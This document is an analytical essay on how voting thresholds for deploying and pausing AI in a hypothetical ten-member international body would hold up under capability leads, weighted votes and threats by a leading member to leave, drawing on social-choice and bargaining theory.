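A high threshold can fail the test even if amending it requires a unanimous vote. Gafni proves that a rule fails if the members could form three blocs and no two of those blocs together would have enough votes to pass a proposal. Suppose the ten-member body has a deployment threshold of 8 and divides into blocs of three, three and four. Two blocs support each release and the third opposes it, with each bloc equally likely to be the one opposed. Two blocs have at most seven votes together, so every release fails and each member loses two times out of three. With a threshold of 6, every release would pass and each member would win two times out of three. All ten would therefore vote for the change, and the unanimity requirement would not protect the threshold of 8 because no member would gain from keeping it.

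*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) assumes that members care about their own voting power and not about how likely they are to support future proposals. This assumption suits founders who have little idea what their body will vote on. The paper also lets the amendment rule apply to itself, and assumes that a change can pass if some members of the winning coalition gain and none loses. Indifferent members might vote for the change in return for money or concessions elsewhere, as is common in diplomacy.

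Under these assumptions, simple majority with two-thirds amendment is not stable, but simple majority with unanimous amendment still is. More generally, a constitution is unstable if no member has a veto over amendments. A ten-member body that required seven votes to deploy and nine to amend its rules would be unstable, because any nine members could take away the tenth member's vote and share that member's power among themselves.

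Many real constitutions have no formal veto over amendments and still rarely change their voting rules. Hermida-Rivera attributes this to political parties. A party with more than a third of the seats has an informal veto over two-thirds amendments if its members vote together. By the same reasoning, two allies that always voted together in the nine-vote body would have a veto over amendments, but an amendment rule that depended on their alliance would last only as long as the alliance did.

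### Generations, foresight and other criteria

Barbera and Jackson's voters are a fixed group, and each gives the same weight to every win. In *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004), Messner and Polborn replace this group with overlapping generations. As Barbera and Jackson describe the model, reforms have immediate costs and later benefits, and generations differ in size. Older voters have less time to enjoy the benefits, so a voter's interest in reform changes predictably with age. Voters therefore have a reason to choose a threshold that will suit them later, and those who expect to be older when the rule applies may want a higher one. A member of an AI body might reason similarly if it expected its position in AI to improve or weaken before the important votes.

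Barbera and Jackson's voters also look only one step ahead. *Stable set and voting rules* (Kultti and Miettinen, 2007) uses a different test, which counts a set of rules as stable if no rule in the set defeats another and every rule outside it loses to at least one inside. Hermida-Rivera reports that with infinitely many voters exactly one such set always exists, and that it contains all of Barbera and Jackson's self-stable rules. The approach therefore gives an answer even when no single rule is self-stable, but it may be of little use for a ten-member body. In a very large population, the share of voters who will support a change is often almost certain in advance, which removes the uncertainty that drives preferences over thresholds. Barbera and Jackson deliberately avoided infinite populations for this reason.

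In a 2009 paper, Kultti and Miettinen added further levels, with a third rule for amending the second, a fourth for amending the third, and so on. According to Hermida-Rivera, they found that stable constitutions generally use the same voting threshold from the second level onwards. Extra levels would then make a treaty more complex without giving it a new kind of protection.

Gafni's work on foresight considers bodies of four and five members, which are closer in size to a joint AI body. In these bodies, some of the rules that last only when members have foresight serve the members better as a group than the rules that last without it. He has no general result for larger bodies.

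Coelho replaces self-stability with the maximin criterion, which selects the threshold that makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible. Hermida-Rivera notes that this is often not simple majority, though it is in the body with four cautious and six eager members. At a threshold of 6, the cautious members are worst off and win about 6.6 per cent of the time. At 7, the eager members are worst off and win about 4.7 per cent of the time. But the maximin threshold of 6 isn't self-stable if six votes can amend it, because the eager members would cut it to 4.

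Houy (2006) compared constitutions by their degree of stability instead of classifying each as stable or unstable. The title of his note, *La Constitution européenne est 50,13 %-stable*, gives the European constitution's score.

### Which constitutions last and which are good

Barbera and Jackson try to explain which constitutions can survive, and they expressly don't claim that those constitutions are better. A stable constitution can be very unequal. For example, Gafni's result for unanimous amendment also covers a body in which three members make every decision by majority vote and the rest have no say. Everyone could vote on an amendment, but whatever the members expected, no alternative would be better for all three rulers, so the arrangement would last.

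Barbera and Jackson also don't model how members arrive at a stable constitution, or which one they would choose if several were available. They don't explain why founders would allow amendments by less than unanimity, beyond observing that societies want some flexibility. Their model has one ordinary rule for all business, whereas a joint AI body would probably have different thresholds for releases, budgets and appointments.

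An experiment suggests that founders may not choose the thresholds that theory recommends. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) asked 130 people in groups of five to propose voting thresholds before they knew whether a project would benefit or harm them. In one case, each person had a two-thirds chance of gaining 2 euros from the project and a one-third chance of losing 5. The best threshold for the group was four votes, because the group would lose 4 euros overall if three people gained and two lost, but would gain 3 euros if four gained and one lost.

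Participants proposed higher thresholds when the possible losses were larger, but they adjusted them too little. A rule that let one person decide the outcome was best in a third of the tasks, yet 73 per cent of participants never proposed one. On average, the groups would have forgone more than a third of the possible gains under the participants' choices. Participants also chose higher thresholds when losses were more likely, although in theory only the size of the gains and losses should matter. The same mistaken intuition makes a supermajority seem natural for a body of equally cautious members. Governments would have more time and better advice than these participants, but if a body's founders shared the intuition, they could set a threshold that its members later had reason to change.

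Stability also depends on members' views staying much the same. Barbera and Jackson expect a self-stable constitution to last a "long" time only relative to how long a society's views have some continuity. In the body of four cautious and six eager members, a single seven-vote rule would not last if one cautious member became eager. If amendments required eight votes, the seven-vote threshold would last through that change, and if they required nine, it would last through two such changes.

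## How a capability lead changes the thresholds members want

A capability shift can change how often a member favours release (p) and the member's stake ratio (x), which is its gain from a deployment it wants divided by its loss from one it opposes. In a body that ties votes to investment or computing power, the shift can also change how many votes the member has. No joint AI body has been through such a shift, so its effects have to be worked out from the model.

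### When more members favour release

The method that Barbera and Jackson used for six eager members (p = 0.99) and four cautious ones (p = 0.01) also works for other divisions of the ten-member body:

| Eager members | Cautious members | Threshold the eager want | Threshold the cautious want | Self-stable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6, 7, 8 |
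| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7, 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5, 9 |

A single seven-vote rule survives with anywhere from three to six eager members, but not with seven or eight.

A capability lead can make the leader more eager to release without changing which rules are self-stable. Suppose the leader is already one of six eager members, and its lead raises its p from 0.99 to 0.999. Its favourite threshold falls from 4 to 1, because it is now the member most likely to support a release. But it still has one vote, and the self-stable rules are still 7 and 8. The seven-vote rule becomes vulnerable when a cautious member changes sides, perhaps because that member has built its own frontier system or the leader has promised it early access.

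A lead can also make the other members more cautious. If the lead alarmed all nine of them, leaving the leader as the only eager member, everyone would in theory prefer a threshold of 6 to one of 7. But the change would raise each cautious member's chance of being on the winning side by only about one in a billion, so they would have little reason to reopen a treaty.

Even when the seven eager members can amend the rule, they gain less from the amendment than from having a seventh supporter. With six eager members and a threshold of 7, each of them gets its way only 4.7 per cent of the time, because every release needs a cautious member's vote. With seven eager members and the same threshold, the figure is 94 per cent. Cutting the threshold to 4 raises it to 99 per cent and lowers the figure for the three remaining cautious members from 7.6 per cent to 1 per cent. The amendment mainly protects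 the eager members in case some of them later oppose a release that the others want.

To keep the threshold at 7, the body needs a separate amendment rule that requires more votes than there are eager members. If nine of the ten members are eager, the rule must require unanimity, and if all ten are, no amendment rule can keep the threshold at 7.

A brief shift in opinion can have a permanent effect when the eager members have just enough votes to pass an amendment. Suppose amendments always take seven votes. Seven eager members cut the deployment threshold to 4, and then one of them becomes cautious again. The four cautious members now want a threshold of 8, but they are three votes short.

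### When members have more to gain or lose

These calculations assume that members care as much about getting a release they want as about stopping one they oppose. In their closing remarks, Barbera and Jackson suggest relaxing this assumption by giving a member x when it supports a change that passes, and still 1 when it opposes a change that fails. They don't calculate the resulting thresholds, but doing so takes only a few steps for members with the same p.

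If exactly k of n such members support a release, each has a k/n chance of being a supporter, who gains x if the release goes ahead. Each has an (n − k)/n chance of being an opponent, who loses 1. A member wants k votes to be enough if

x × k/n > (n − k)/n, which simplifies to k > n/(1 + x).

The preferred deployment threshold is therefore the smallest whole number above n/(1 + x). For ten members, with the pause threshold that fits it:

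| Stake ratio (x) | n/(1 + x) | Preferred deployment threshold | Matching pause threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 7 |

Members who think an unwanted release harms them twice as much as a wanted one benefits them (a stake ratio of x = 1/2) would all choose the founding thresholds of seven votes to deploy and four to pause. This imbalance in stakes gives them a reason for a supermajority, which shared caution alone could not. As long as all ten members have this ratio, none of them wants to change the thresholds, so the thresholds would last under any amendment rule. If their ratio were 2, they would all want four votes to deploy and seven to pause.

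A lead probably makes the members' stake ratios diverge. The leaders may expect more profit or military advantage from the releases they want, while the others may fear that a release they oppose would leave them permanently behind. Suppose three leaders move to x = 2 and the other seven stay at 1/2. The leaders now want a threshold of 4, but they have only three votes, and 7 is the only self-stable rule. If the seven become more fearful and their stake ratio drops to 0.3, they want a threshold of 8 and have exactly the seven votes needed to raise it. A lead held by a few members can therefore tighten the rule. Loosening it would take at least seven members who expect to gain from release.

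Unequal stakes can also leave a body without any self-stable rule, even if it has only two types of member, as Barbera and Jackson point out. We can build an example with ten members who have the same p, six with x = 2 and four with x = 1. The six want a threshold of 4 and the four want 6. The six have enough votes to change a rule of 6 to 4, and the four have enough to change a rule of 4 back to 6. The six can also lower a rule of 5, and all ten members would vote to change any threshold below 4 or above 6.

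When members also differ in p, each one still considers its chance of being among k supporters, but compares that chance with 1/(1 + x) instead of one-half. With x = 1/2, the chance has to exceed two-thirds. In the body with seven eager members and three cautious ones, the eager members would then cut the threshold from 7 to 5 instead of 4. They would keep it at 7 only if an unwanted release were more than six times as bad for them as a wanted one was good. A shared fear of bad releases therefore does little to stop the threshold from being lowered once seven members expect to favour almost every release.

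Barbera and Jackson think it natural that members who favour change more often would also care more about getting it. If so, members can still be ordered from most to least permissive, as when only p varied. A leader may not fit this pattern, because it might support very few releases but gain enormously from them. Its preferences could then fail to match its place in that order, which would make coalitions harder to predict.

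### When votes follow investment or computing power

Founders might give members votes in proportion to their contributions, as companies do with shareholders. A capability lead can then change who controls deployment even if no member changes its views or proposes an amendment.

A hypothetical body needs two-thirds of the votes to deploy, and votes are proportional to investment. The leader has invested 52 units and the others 48. The table shows how the leader's position changes as it invests more and the others invest nothing further.

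| Leader's contribution | Leader's share of the votes | Share of the others' votes it needs to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52% | 31% |
| 61 | 56% | 24% |
| 72 | 60% | 17% |
| 85 | 64% | 8% |
| 97.5 | 67% | none |

Deployment takes a two-thirds vote, so at 52 per cent the leader can block any deployment but needs allies to start one. If it increases its contribution by slightly less than 90 per cent, its share reaches 67 per cent and it can deploy alone. The other members then hold 33 per cent and can no longer pause, because the pause threshold that matches a two-thirds deployment threshold is just over one-third. If amendments also take two-thirds, the leader can rewrite every other rule.

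If pausing takes a simple majority, as it apparently would under Forethought's draft, a leader with 52 per cent of the vote can keep any running system going. The other members lack the power to pause it from the start, because they have only 48 per cent.

Votes tied to computing power could be even more lopsided. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that the US has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. In a body with only those two members, the US would hold 87.5 per cent of the votes. Other members would together need more than two and a half times China's capacity to bring the US share below two-thirds.

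Founders could prevent this by fixing the weights in the treaty, capping any one member's share, or counting members as well as weighted votes. If deployment required two-thirds of the weighted votes and the support of six of the ten members, a leader with 67 per cent of the weighted votes would still need five partners. But a leader that pays for most of the computers may object to a cap and ask for its removal in return for further investment.

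### Leaders that want caution and followers that want release

A leader does not necessarily want looser rules. In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal.

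A leader might make such a request for at least two reasons. It may see the dangers earlier than others because it has the most advanced systems, or it may like a slowdown because its rivals have to slow down too, which keeps it in front. Both motives may be present, and a public essay isn't enough to tell which matters more. A government with a lead would also have military reasons that a company lacks. Still, the example shows that being ahead doesn't reliably make a developer permissive.

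A pause on all training keeps the members in the same order, so Salib's argument that China would reject permanent second place applies directly to it. By contrast, a ceiling on the computing power used in training lets the others keep growing after the leader reaches it, until they reach it too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies such a ceiling and notes that better data and algorithms would still improve AI systems beneath it. A leader might therefore accept a ceiling if its advantage lay in algorithms, but would have more to lose if that advantage lay in the number of its chips.

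The founding thresholds of 4 and 7 would suit a leader that wanted to preserve its lead. With only three allies, it could call a pause and then block every motion to resume. Finke expects that some actors may spend resources to keep an agreement in force even after AI development has become safe. He warns that if the agreement relaxed its limits only after a period without AI incidents, such an actor could deliberately cause incidents.

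A leader may also have mixed feelings about releasing its own systems. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that leading companies will increasingly keep their best models for internal use, because preparing a public release takes effort they could spend on building the next model, and releases may provoke governments and the public. The long-term prize for reaching superintelligence first is also much larger than the revenue from current products. Liberty (2026) quotes a senior OpenAI employee in *Living One Model Ahead* who called the company's Astra model probably its biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. He added that its effect on productivity had let his team bring some plans forward by six months.

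Outsiders may then be the ones asking for deployment. Patel describes a proposal by Amodei for a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. He argues that this would reduce the concentration of power inside the leading company and give everyone else a chance to find the model's faults. Member states behind in AI would have similar reasons to favour release, and would also want the medical and economic benefits. They could just as plausibly fear release. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some people inside these companies doubt that their strongest models should ever be released.

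In the ten-member body, the two kinds of deployment could produce opposite disputes. Suppose the three leaders almost always favour using new systems in their own laboratories and almost never favour public release, while the other seven members want the reverse. For internal use, the body has three eager members and seven cautious ones, and 7 is the only self-stable threshold. For public release, it has seven eager members and three cautious ones, and the seven followers can cut the threshold to 4 against the leaders' wishes. Barbera and Jackson observe that different types of issue may call for different voting rules because voters' p's differ between them. If a treaty set one threshold for both kinds of deployment, each side would have to accept a rule it dislikes on one issue to get the rule it prefers on the other.

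### How large the lead is and who can see it

Recent estimates put the US six to nine months ahead of China. Finke assumes about seven months, and Wang gives a range of six to nine. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026) describes Chinese models as falling behind by up to nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, describes a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

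These figures don't necessarily conflict, since one measures time and the other performance. When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, a small difference can represent many months of work. The newspaper also has a reason to present the gap as small, and American companies seeking support have a reason to present it as precarious or large. For a vote on thresholds, time is probably the more useful measure, because it indicates how long a follower would have to wait before it could offer a similar system.

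The expected length of a lead matters as much as its size. A member that is seven months ahead but thinks others may overtake it has some reason to keep thresholds that would protect it if it fell behind. A member that expects to stay ahead has much less reason to keep them. Finke argues that signatories' incentives on entering a treaty may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next.

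A lead can also grow in capability while staying the same length in months. In a November 2026 assessment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If the whole US frontier had sped up by the same amount, a seven-month lead would contain about as much progress as a fourteen-month lead did a year earlier.

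Estimates of how fast a developer's models are improving can be quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with other analysis choices producing results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

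Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from released products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Data from unreleased models ruled that out. To get such data, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. Even then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

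That reason would apply more strongly between rival states. The other members of a joint AI body would want proof of how far ahead the leader was before they voted on new thresholds, but the best proof might also help them catch up. Inspectors could examine the proof on their behalf, as METR did, and report only their conclusions. The members would then have to trust the inspectors' judgment on the question that divided them.

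The judgment could also arrive late. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models understated the acceleration then under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, more than three months after the date of the models.

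A member with a hidden capability lead can benefit from choosing when to reveal it. If ten members had equal stakes and believed they were alike, they would all slightly prefer a threshold of 6 to one of 7, so a proposal to lower it from 7 to 6 would seem routine. A member that had privately built a much stronger system could make that proposal first and reveal the system afterwards. Members could guard against this by requiring disclosure before any vote on thresholds, or by having every amendment take effect only well after it is adopted.

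Allocating votes by computing power would also fail to reflect a lead of this kind. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A member could therefore gain a large capability advantage without gaining votes, while a member that was not ahead could gain votes by buying chips. The leader would want to show its lead if votes followed measured capability, but it would have a reason to hide that lead if seeing it made the other members more cautious.

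### Refusing a change because of what may follow

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) study members who look beyond the next vote. In their model, each decision can change who controls later ones.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives to it are unstable. They give the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy and would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would prefer the constitutional one. Members may likewise resist a change that would make everyone better off if further changes would follow.

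The same thing can happen with deployment thresholds. Suppose ten members each favour half of all releases, but their stake ratios differ. Six have x = 2 and want a threshold of 4. One, the moderate, has x = 0.8 and wants 6. Three have x = 1/2 and want 7. The body has a single rule, currently a threshold of 7.

The six propose lowering the threshold from 7 votes to 6. They need seven votes to do this, and the moderate, who prefers 6 to 7, could provide the seventh. But once the threshold is 6, the six can lower it again without the moderate. They would stop at 5, because at 4 the other four members could raise it again. The moderate prefers 7 to 5, so if it foresees the second cut, it votes against the first. The threshold then stays at 7, although seven of the ten members prefer 6.

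With a separate amendment rule of seven votes, however, the moderate can safely agree to cut the threshold to 6. The six would still need a seventh vote to cut it further, and the moderate would refuse. Because a fixed amendment rule protects members against further cuts, it can make them more willing to accept a small first one. If the other members want to keep the threshold at 7, they need an amendment rule of at least eight votes.

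In *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin add shifts in power that come from outside the voting process, some expected and some not. A group in power may then choose institutions partly to limit what a future ruler could do. In one application, the chance that radicals will seize power can lead the current rulers to repress them, and even to repress less radical groups.

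Capability shifts are changes of this kind, and they give followers a reason to refuse concessions that would be harmless if power did not shift. In the body with weighted votes, the leader's 52 per cent is well below both 60 per cent and two-thirds, so a follower that wanted somewhat easier deployment might accept 60 per cent as the deployment threshold. But the leader could reach 60 per cent alone by increasing its contribution by 38 per cent, while reaching two-thirds would take an 85 per cent increase. A follower that expected the leader to keep investing could reasonably vote against the lower threshold, even if it would have supported every release that the change allowed in the first year.

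## When the leading member can leave or act alone

A follower can vote against an amendment, but its vote can't stop a leader from ignoring the body. This problem doesn't arise in Barbera and Jackson's model, where the result of every vote is carried out. No court or police force could make a state keep an AI system switched off, so a threshold among states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members obey it because obeying is in their own interest.

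### Obeying a vote without an enforcer

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models voting among states that can't be forced to comply. N members repeatedly decide whether to act together, for example by raising a common tariff. The action works only if every member takes part, and then each gains B. Taking part costs a member either θL or θH, with θL < B < θH, so members with the low cost favour the action and members with the high cost oppose it. Each member learns its own cost before a vote, but when the members choose the voting rule, they don't know which side they will be on and all have the same prospects.

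Among a joint AI body's decisions, a pause best fits this description because it achieves little if a member with a frontier system carries on.

If k members favour the action, they gain k(B − θL) in total and the others lose (N − k)(θH − B). The gains are at least as large as the losses once k reaches

q* = ⌈N(θH − B)/(θH − θL)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is essentially the n/(1 + x) formula for members with the same stake ratio, because x here is (B − θL)/(θH − B). If someone could enforce the votes, q* would be the best rule for everyone.

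Without an enforcer, an outvoted member saves θH − B by not taking part. Maggi and Morelli assume that the members then never act together again, so the defector loses whatever it would have gained from later decisions. It complies only if

θH − B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × U(q),

where U(q) is a member's average gain per decision under the rule q. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a member gives to the next decision compared with the present one. It is higher when governments are stable and when the body makes decisions often.

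Unanimity doesn't have to meet this condition, because it never requires a member to act against its own wishes. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best self-enforcing rule is q* if δ is above a critical level and unanimity if δ is below it. Raising the quota from q* to something short of unanimity doesn't help, because an outvoted member still gains just as much by defecting, and staying in the body becomes less valuable.

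### How patient the losing side must be

Maggi and Morelli give an example with two members, B = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.2. When the members disagree, acting together gives one of them 0.5 and costs the other 0.2, a total gain of 0.3, so one vote in favour should be enough. Suppose each member is equally likely to have either cost, independently of the other. A quarter of the time both are in favour and gain 0.5 each. Half the time they disagree and gain an average of 0.15 each. Otherwise both are opposed and nothing happens. Each member therefore gains an average of 0.2 per decision.

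| | θH = 1.2 | θH = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What an outvoted member saves by defecting | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average gain per decision | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The critical discount factor is the saving divided by the sum of the saving and the average gain. When θH rises to 1.4, one vote is still the efficient quota, but the temptation to defect doubles while the body becomes less valuable. (Maggi and Morelli's general results assume a quota of more than half the members, which one vote out of two is not, but the compliance condition is the same.)

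Fast AI progress could also lower the leader's discount factor. Suppose the leader would normally weight the next decision at 0.9, but sees a one-in-four chance that it will no longer need the body by then. Its discount factor falls to 0.675, which is high enough for compliance in the first column but not the second.

Maggi and Morelli find that an efficient majority rule is easier to enforce when members' preferences are more closely correlated, because each member expects to lose fewer votes. If the two members with θH = 1.4 agreed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.73 to 0.66. Shared safety evaluations might therefore make a pause rule easier to keep if they bring members' views closer together.

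### Easy pauses and the leader's consent

In Maggi and Morelli's model, doing nothing requires no enforcement. A joint AI body is different because a member with its own frontier system can run that system without anyone's help. Both a pause and a refusal to authorise a launch therefore require the leading member to hold back when it would rather go ahead.

The rule that needs no enforcement in such a body restrains members only when all of them agree. In the ten-member body, that means ten votes to pause and, by the formula for matching thresholds, one vote to deploy, whereas the founders wanted four votes to pause and seven to deploy. This is an inference from the model, but it points to a conflict between caution and voluntary compliance. Letting a few members impose a pause is more cautious, but members are more likely to comply voluntarily if the pause requires the consent of every member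 that could ignore it.

The conflict is likely to be worst on the gravest decisions. Maggi and Morelli show that when a body handles both high-stakes and low-stakes issues, the best self-enforcing arrangement for a range of discount factors is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority rule on low-stakes ones. This is because members for whom compliance is most burdensome gain more by defecting when the stakes are high. But founders would most want pausing to be easy on those high-stakes decisions.

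A ten-member example shows how much depends on the leader. Suppose each member independently favours half of all proposed pauses, gaining 0.5 from a pause it favours and losing 0.25 from one it opposes. The efficient pause threshold is then 4, as in the founding rules, and members comply if their discount factor is at least 0.65. Now suppose one member pulls ahead and so loses more from a pause it opposes. The table shows the average gain per proposed pause if every member complies, compared with no member ever pausing.

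| Rule for pausing | Each other member | Leader that loses 0.5 | Leader that loses 0.7 | Leader that loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 votes | 0.134 | 0.041 | −0.034 | −0.146 |
| 5 votes | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.012 | −0.063 |
| 6 votes | 0.093 | 0.062 | 0.036 | −0.002 |
| 7 votes | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| 4 votes, including the leader's | 0.067 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| All 10 votes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

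A leader that loses 0.5 from an unwanted pause still gains from membership under the four-vote rule, but it will obey one only if its discount factor is at least 0.92. If it loses 0.7 or more, membership under that rule leaves it worse off than no agreement, so it won't stay, however patient it is.

Requiring unanimity would destroy almost all of the body's value, but if only the leader had a veto, the other members would lose just half of it, since the leader favours half of the pauses. Maggi and Morelli expect in their conclusion, but do not prove, that if some countries have less to lose from a break-up, the best self-enforcing rule will sometimes give those countries a veto. In *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, Macé and Treibich find that when cooperation is voluntary, the groups with the least incentive to cooperate should get more votes than their stakes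 would justify, and that some may need a veto if decisions can't be enforced.

*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) also extends Maggi and Morelli's model to unequal members and finds that weighted votes can implement the best self-enforcing rule. But its main model gives every country the same payoff from having no organisation, so it doesn't directly cover a leader that would do better alone.

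Giving the leader a veto has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The other members get fewer of the pauses they want but must still obey those they dislike, so the discount factor they need rises from 0.65 to 0.79. The veto also hurts the other members much more if the leader seldom favours a pause. If it favoured one in ten instead of half, each of them would gain only about 0.013 per proposal.

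The punishment in the model is also harder to apply to a leader. Maggi and Morelli concede that members might not carry out a threat to end all cooperation, since they would soon want to start again. They suggest expelling the defector instead, which would hurt the remaining members only a little. But if the other nine members can't pause effectively without the leader, expelling it hurts them about as much as ending the body would, and they have a strong reason to let it back in on easier terms.

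### When some members can act without the others

Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that work without full participation, such as the European Union's adoption of the euro without the United Kingdom. In their model of such actions, each participant's benefit grows with the number taking part, and members that stay out get nothing. If the discount factor is too low for majority rule, it is best for the members who voted yes to go ahead by themselves, provided there are enough of them to make the action worthwhile.

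This may let cautious members pause without the leader's agreement, but only if the benefit of pausing without the leader at least matches what they lose by taking part. Suppose a pause by n of the ten members gives each participant a benefit of n/10, and a willing member loses 0.5 by taking part. Five willing members are then enough. But this assumes that every member's participation is equally useful, which is implausible when one of them has the strongest system. If the leader's participation accounts for 60 per cent of the benefit, a pause by the other nine gives each of them 0.4, less than the 0.5 they lose.

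The assumption that outsiders get nothing also fits an AI pause poorly. If a pause prevents a global accident, members that kept developing AI are as safe as those that stopped, and they gain ground on their competitors. Maggi and Morelli leave such cases out because even members that favour the action would be tempted to leave it to others. Their results still hold if little of the benefit reaches outsiders, or if members give up little by taking part. A pause on frontier AI would probably meet neither condition.

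Partial participation works better for precautions that protect only the members who take them. A group of states could keep a system out of their own hospitals or power grids whatever the leader did. Partial participation also works well for deployment, since willing members can use a system and share the proceeds among themselves. The option to act without everyone therefore favors members who want to deploy over those who want to pause, and the conflict between making pauses easy and relying on voluntary compliance remains.

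### Why a rising leader can't promise restraint

The compliance condition assumes that members' prospects stay the same from one decision to the next. A capability shift changes the leader's outside option, which is what it can obtain by leaving or acting alone. A future leader might try to reassure the other members by promising never to use its stronger position to reopen the thresholds. Research on the causes of war explains why they might not believe that promise.

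Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two states that bargain over the same issue in every period while one of them grows stronger. Both would prefer some lasting settlement to war. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the other will have to give way. The most the rising state can do beforehand is concede everything for the present period. If that isn't enough to compensate the declining state for what it will lose later, the declining state attacks while it still has the advantage. It attacks because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked.

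This can happen even when neither state misjudges the other. Fearon distinguishes such commitment problems from conflicts that arise because states hide their strength or resolve. For a joint AI body, this means inspectors could tell members how far ahead the leader was without making the leader's promises any more credible.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Two sides share a stream of benefits with a total value of T. Each can secure some amount by force, or by another costly move that ends the bargaining. Call these amounts M₁ for the rising side and M₂ for the other. Next period the rising side will be able to secure a larger amount, M₁′. Bargaining must fail if

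δM₁′ − M₁ > T − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two sides would waste by breaking off.

Suppose a joint AI body produces benefits worth 1 each year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. The leader could secure 3 by leaving now. The other members could secure 6 by breaking with it now, perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips while that would still set it back. These add up to 9, so a break would waste 1. If the leader will be able to secure 5 next year, the most it can credibly offer the others is all of this year's benefits plus the remainder of next year's stream, or 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5. That is less than 6, so the others do better by breaking with it now. If the leader will be able to secure only 4 next year, it can offer them 6.4, and an agreement is possible.

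A slow gain in capability may thus leave room for agreement where a fast one would not, even if the leader ends up equally far ahead. The members' most likely early move is to call a pause, which is much milder than war. Four followers that expected the leader to stop needing the body could do so before that happened, even if they had no particular objection to the AI system running at the time. The leader would see this as an abuse of the pause threshold and might leave sooner.

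*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the more extreme case of a state close to developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon is more cautious in his reading of history. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power in 1914 made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it by itself. If the same holds for AI, a rapid shift would be most dangerous when members were also unsure of one another's capabilities or intentions.

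### Changing a threshold by threatening to leave

The ten-member calculation can show how a leader might change a threshold that no vote would otherwise change. Suppose amendments must be unanimous and the leader loses 1 from an unwanted pause. Each of the other nine members gains 0.134 per proposal under the four-vote rule and 0.052 under a seven-vote rule. If all ten had to stay, the nine would vote against raising the pause threshold, and any one of them could block it.

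The leader, however, loses 0.146 per proposal under the four-vote rule, so its threat to leave is credible. If it leaves and pauses stop working, the others get nothing. All nine members then prefer a threshold of 7 to the leader's departure, so the amendment passes unanimously. A strict amendment rule can protect a threshold when only some members want to change it, but it can't when every member is better off giving way.

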